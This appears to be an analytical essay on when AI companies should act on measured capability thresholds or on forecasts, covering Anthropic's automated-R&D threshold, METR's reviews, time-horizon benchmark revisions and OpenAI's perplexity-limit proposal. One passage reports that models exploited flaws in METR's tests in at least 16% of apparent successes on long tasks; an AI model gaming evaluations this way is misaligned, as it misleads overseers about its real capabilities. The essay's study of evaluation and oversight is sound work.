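In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before because models were approaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

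No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's November assessment. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows the change through the company's documents:

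| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Early November | Share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus | The company has met it |

The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model, while the second rests on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because its first condition covers both observed and expected progress. Anthropic's measured threshold therefore included a forecast, which determined the outcome.

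Acting on an expectation can let a company respond sooner than waiting for a measurement, which is useful for an early warning. But it also brings back the disagreements that measurement was supposed to avoid. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on current progress.

Whether the threshold has been met depends partly on how the company counts AI's contribution and which baseline it uses. If progress is twice as fast and AI explains 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. That is enough if the threshold requires total progress to double mainly because of AI, but not if it requires AI alone to double the pace. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If that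 rate was 20% above the average for METR's period, a twofold speedup by METR's measure would be only about 1.7-fold by the policy's.

A threshold for researchers' productivity would have led to a very different conclusion. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra explains how this could fit with a twofold speedup in overall progress. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, so doubling the overall pace requires research on better methods to speed up more than twofold, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if it matters as much as labour, speeding up research through labour alone requires the square of the desired speedup, or four to nine times as much labour. Progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, which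 raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labour.

### Revisions to the measurements

METR's time horizon is a natural candidate for a threshold because it measures AI's abilities in hours of human work. But METR revises this measure too. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR changed 53 of its test's tasks in January, removed 15 and added 73 new ones, so the total rose from 170 to 228.

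| Measure | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's time horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Time horizon of one version of GPT-4 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

If a company had promised to act at three hours, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold on METR's old test and above it on the new one, although the model had not changed. METR thought the new test was better but acknowledged that it measured a slightly different quantity. Changing the test behind a company's threshold is like redefining the milestone in a forecast.

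METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR now lists Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, down from the 14.5 hours it first reported. Both figures are well within the range of 5 to 61 hours that METR gave for the best public models that spring. METR also found that models had exploited flaws in the tests in at least 16% of their apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

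By May, the best models were reaching the limits of the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A company with a 40-hour threshold could therefore know that a model had a long time horizon without knowing whether the horizon exceeded 40 hours.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. A rule that called for new safeguards at every tenfold increase would space them unevenly in terms of difficulty.

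In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks, such as designing new evaluations for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, although the best recent ones had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A company could base a threshold on a human judgement like this one, but different judges might apply different standards.

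Benchmarks may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, which would make a threshold based on them trigger too early. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google had measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At one doubling every 131 days, a 33-fold gap equals about 22 months of progress, and Naam thinks the gap is growing.

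The benchmark can still be useful as a warning. A company could instead base its threshold on internal work, but outsiders would find the result harder to check, and competitors would be measuring different tasks.

### The dispute over a shared limit

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

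OpenAI, through its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. It is the log score in another form. If a model's average log score per word is −2.08, its perplexity is e^2.08, or 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

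Perplexity has some advantages as a threshold. It is a single number, and models never reach a maximum score the way they do on a test with 228 tasks. Companies could calculate it for every model on the same hidden text.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and training strengthens whatever works. This can make a model much better at research or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

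A broader index would close some of these loopholes but would require more choices about which tests to include and how to combine them. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices like these. If companies had to pause at 2, each would have a strong reason to argue for a method that gave it a lower number. An outside body could reduce this problem by choosing the method before seeing any company's results.

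### The case for thresholds

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 gives up little by promising strict security for any model that can automate research, because they don't expect the promise to apply soon. The same promise gives someone who expects AGI in 2027 a protection they think will apply next year.

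A threshold also responds to surprises that forecasters miss. A company that applied the 10% rule to even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive August forecast would have had no reason to prepare for the speedup that METR estimated in November. METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

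Measurements that autumn gave some warning. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. A later estimate was about 1.7, and adding more unreleased models raised it to 1.9. A company using 1.5 as its threshold would have had weeks to act before the speedup reached two.

### The case for forecasts

A few weeks' warning isn't enough for many preparations. Suppose a company thinks a model with an 80-hour time horizon would be dangerous, and its defences take a year to build. It has to start building them while the horizon is still much shorter, and how much shorter depends on how fast the horizon is growing.

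| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon at which to start |
|---|---|---|
| 165 days (old test, since 2023) | 4.6-fold | 17 hours |
| 131 days (new test, since 2023) | 6.9-fold | 12 hours |
| 89 days (new test, since 2024) | 17-fold | 5 hours |

Anyone who sets a threshold for starting slow preparations is therefore making a forecast, whether or not they publish it. If progress is twice as fast as the middle row assumes, the horizon grows 48-fold in a year, and a company that started building its defences when the horizon reached 12 hours will finish them far too late.

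Measuring takes time as well. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published a week later. METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have met the company's threshold on 15 July, but Anthropic announced that the threshold had been met almost four months later. With a doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon would have more than doubled in between. Evaluators who test only released models start even later, because companies use their best models internally first.

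A company can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic issued new versions of its policy on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. It publishes a marked-up copy of each version, so readers can check whether a revision changed a threshold. Frequent revisions may improve a policy, but a promise to act at a fixed threshold is worth less if the company can change the threshold as it gets close.

### Which decisions suit each approach

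Whether a company should act on a forecast date or a measured threshold depends more on how long the action takes than on how important it is. A company can restrict access to a model, add monitoring or delay a release within days, so it can wait for a measurement. It gains little by doing these things a year early, and if it acted on a forecast that moved back and forth, it would impose and lift restrictions needlessly.

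Recruiting evaluators, building a more secure data centre or passing a law can take a year or more, so decisions about when to start have to rest on forecasts. The useful figure is the chance that the milestone will arrive before the preparation is ready, rather than the median date. A company should also set a lower probability for stopping than for starting, since slow projects are usually expensive to restart.

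For some preparations, a company can use both forecasts and measured thresholds. It might design a secure data centre and order equipment when the forecast chance passes 13%, then move its most capable models there when a measurement crosses the threshold. If the forecast later falls to 8%, the company keeps the equipment and waits to move the models. The early work costs relatively little, and the company doesn't take the most disruptive step on a forecast alone.

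### A record of past decisions

Nobody can yet show whether acting on forecast dates or measured thresholds works better, because there are too few decisions to compare. The few available include Anthropic's decisions about its threshold for automated research. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and unclear questions. METR was also less reassured than Anthropic by the August report. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. This suggests that outside review may catch a crossing sooner, but the evidence comes from one company and one evaluator.

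A useful record would list the following for every decision:

- the forecasts and measurements available that day, with their uncertainty
- the line in force and the version of the policy that set it
- what the company did and how long it took
- when the milestone arrived, if it did

Researchers should judge past decisions by the numbers people had at the time, since later corrections would make those decisions look better or worse than they were. For the same reason, a record of GPT-5 should keep both the 138-minute and 214-minute figures.

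They could then run each rule on the same history and add up the costs. Suppose a milestone arrived in four of 20 one-year periods, preparing for a year costs 1, and each arrival a company isn't prepared for costs 10. A forecast rule that prepared nine times and covered three of the arrivals would cost 9 plus 10, or 19. A threshold rule that prepared five times and covered two would cost 5 plus 20, or 25. But preparing every year would cost 20, so in this invented example the forecast rule saves only 1, which hardly justifies following the forecasts.

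Companies have crossed very few dangerous thresholds, but researchers could start by studying smaller milestones, such as a benchmark score or the first time a model completes a particular kind of cyberattack. They would need to record when each ability arrived even if no harm followed, because good preparation can prevent harm, and its absence doesn't show that the preparation was unnecessary. They would also need to analyze separately the cases where a company slowed its research after crossing a threshold, since the slowdown could delay the next milestone.
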